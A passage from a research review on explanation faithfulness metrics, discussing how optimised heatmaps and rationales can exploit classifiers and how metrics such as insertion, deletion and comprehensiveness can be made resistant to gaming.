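- They switched off the parts of the network that mattered most to the original prediction and measured insertion again. The optimised heatmaps kept about 80 per cent of their score, while other methods kept 36 to 46 per cent. The edited images were evidently producing the prediction by a different route.

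Zhang and McMillan then blocked any adjustment that moved the network's internal activity further from its values on the original image. On ResNet50, one version of this constraint gave an insertion score of 0.626, better than any standard method's, and a deletion score of 0.093, better than that of every standard method except Integrated Gradients. Since one set of heatmaps did well on both metrics, the earlier conflict probably came mostly from exploiting the classifier rather than from incompatible targets.

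They acknowledge that switching off parts of a network can create unnatural internal states, and that similarity to the original activity is only a proxy for using the same computation. Even so, the contrast with Zhou and Shah's results makes sense. An image mask can form almost any pattern, so it gives an optimiser many more ways to mislead the classifier than a short sentence, where the only option is to keep or delete whole words.

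If optimising one metric improves another, the two may share a target or a weakness. In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, the improvement is stronger evidence of a shared target when the second metric uses different comparisons, since metrics that share edited inputs can also share errors.

### Resistance to optimisation as a meta-criterion

Hsia and colleagues say that a concerted effort to raise the score on a benchmark should bring about the improvement people want. They cite ImageNet, where reducing errors required real progress in computer vision. By this standard, the explanations that score highest on a faithfulness metric should be those that best identify what the model relied on, even when the person optimising them knows exactly how the metric works.

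At a minimum, explanations unconnected with the model's reasoning should not score well. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) formalises this requirement for explanations written by language models. It defines a metric as α-gameable if a model can score α even when what its explanations mention is statistically independent of what affects its predictions. One existing test gives a perfect score to a model that mentions every inserted word, whether or not the word had any effect. Comprehensiveness fails in a similar way on the wrapped models, where random rationales score 0.75.

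The metric's score should also stay the same when only the model's responses to artificial inputs change. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as defined, can't meet this condition because they measure only those responses. Researchers can reduce the problem by freezing the model before anyone chooses a metric, or by adding a check on the model's internal activity.

A researcher could also favour a preferred method by choosing the combination of metric settings after seeing the results. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) counts at least three free settings in faithfulness metrics. Fixing them in advance prevents this, but explanations can still be optimised for the published settings.

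A test is harder to game if it depends on information the optimiser doesn't have. Zhou and Shah note that nobody can solve their planted-evidence test in the same way, because the explainer doesn't know which words were planted. The test covers only the kinds of evidence that researchers can plant, but it can show whether optimising another metric helps. A researcher could optimise that metric in stages and measure precision at each stage. Zhou and Shah's results allow a rough version of this comparison across methods. Δ rises from 0.578 for SHAP to 0.649 for LIME and 0.720 for the search, while precision rises from 0.77 to 0.79 and then stays at 0.79.

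Metrics that pass such a test could still disagree. On the OR model, searching for the best comprehensiveness would still return a different ranking from searching for the best sufficiency, and neither search would be exploiting a strange input.
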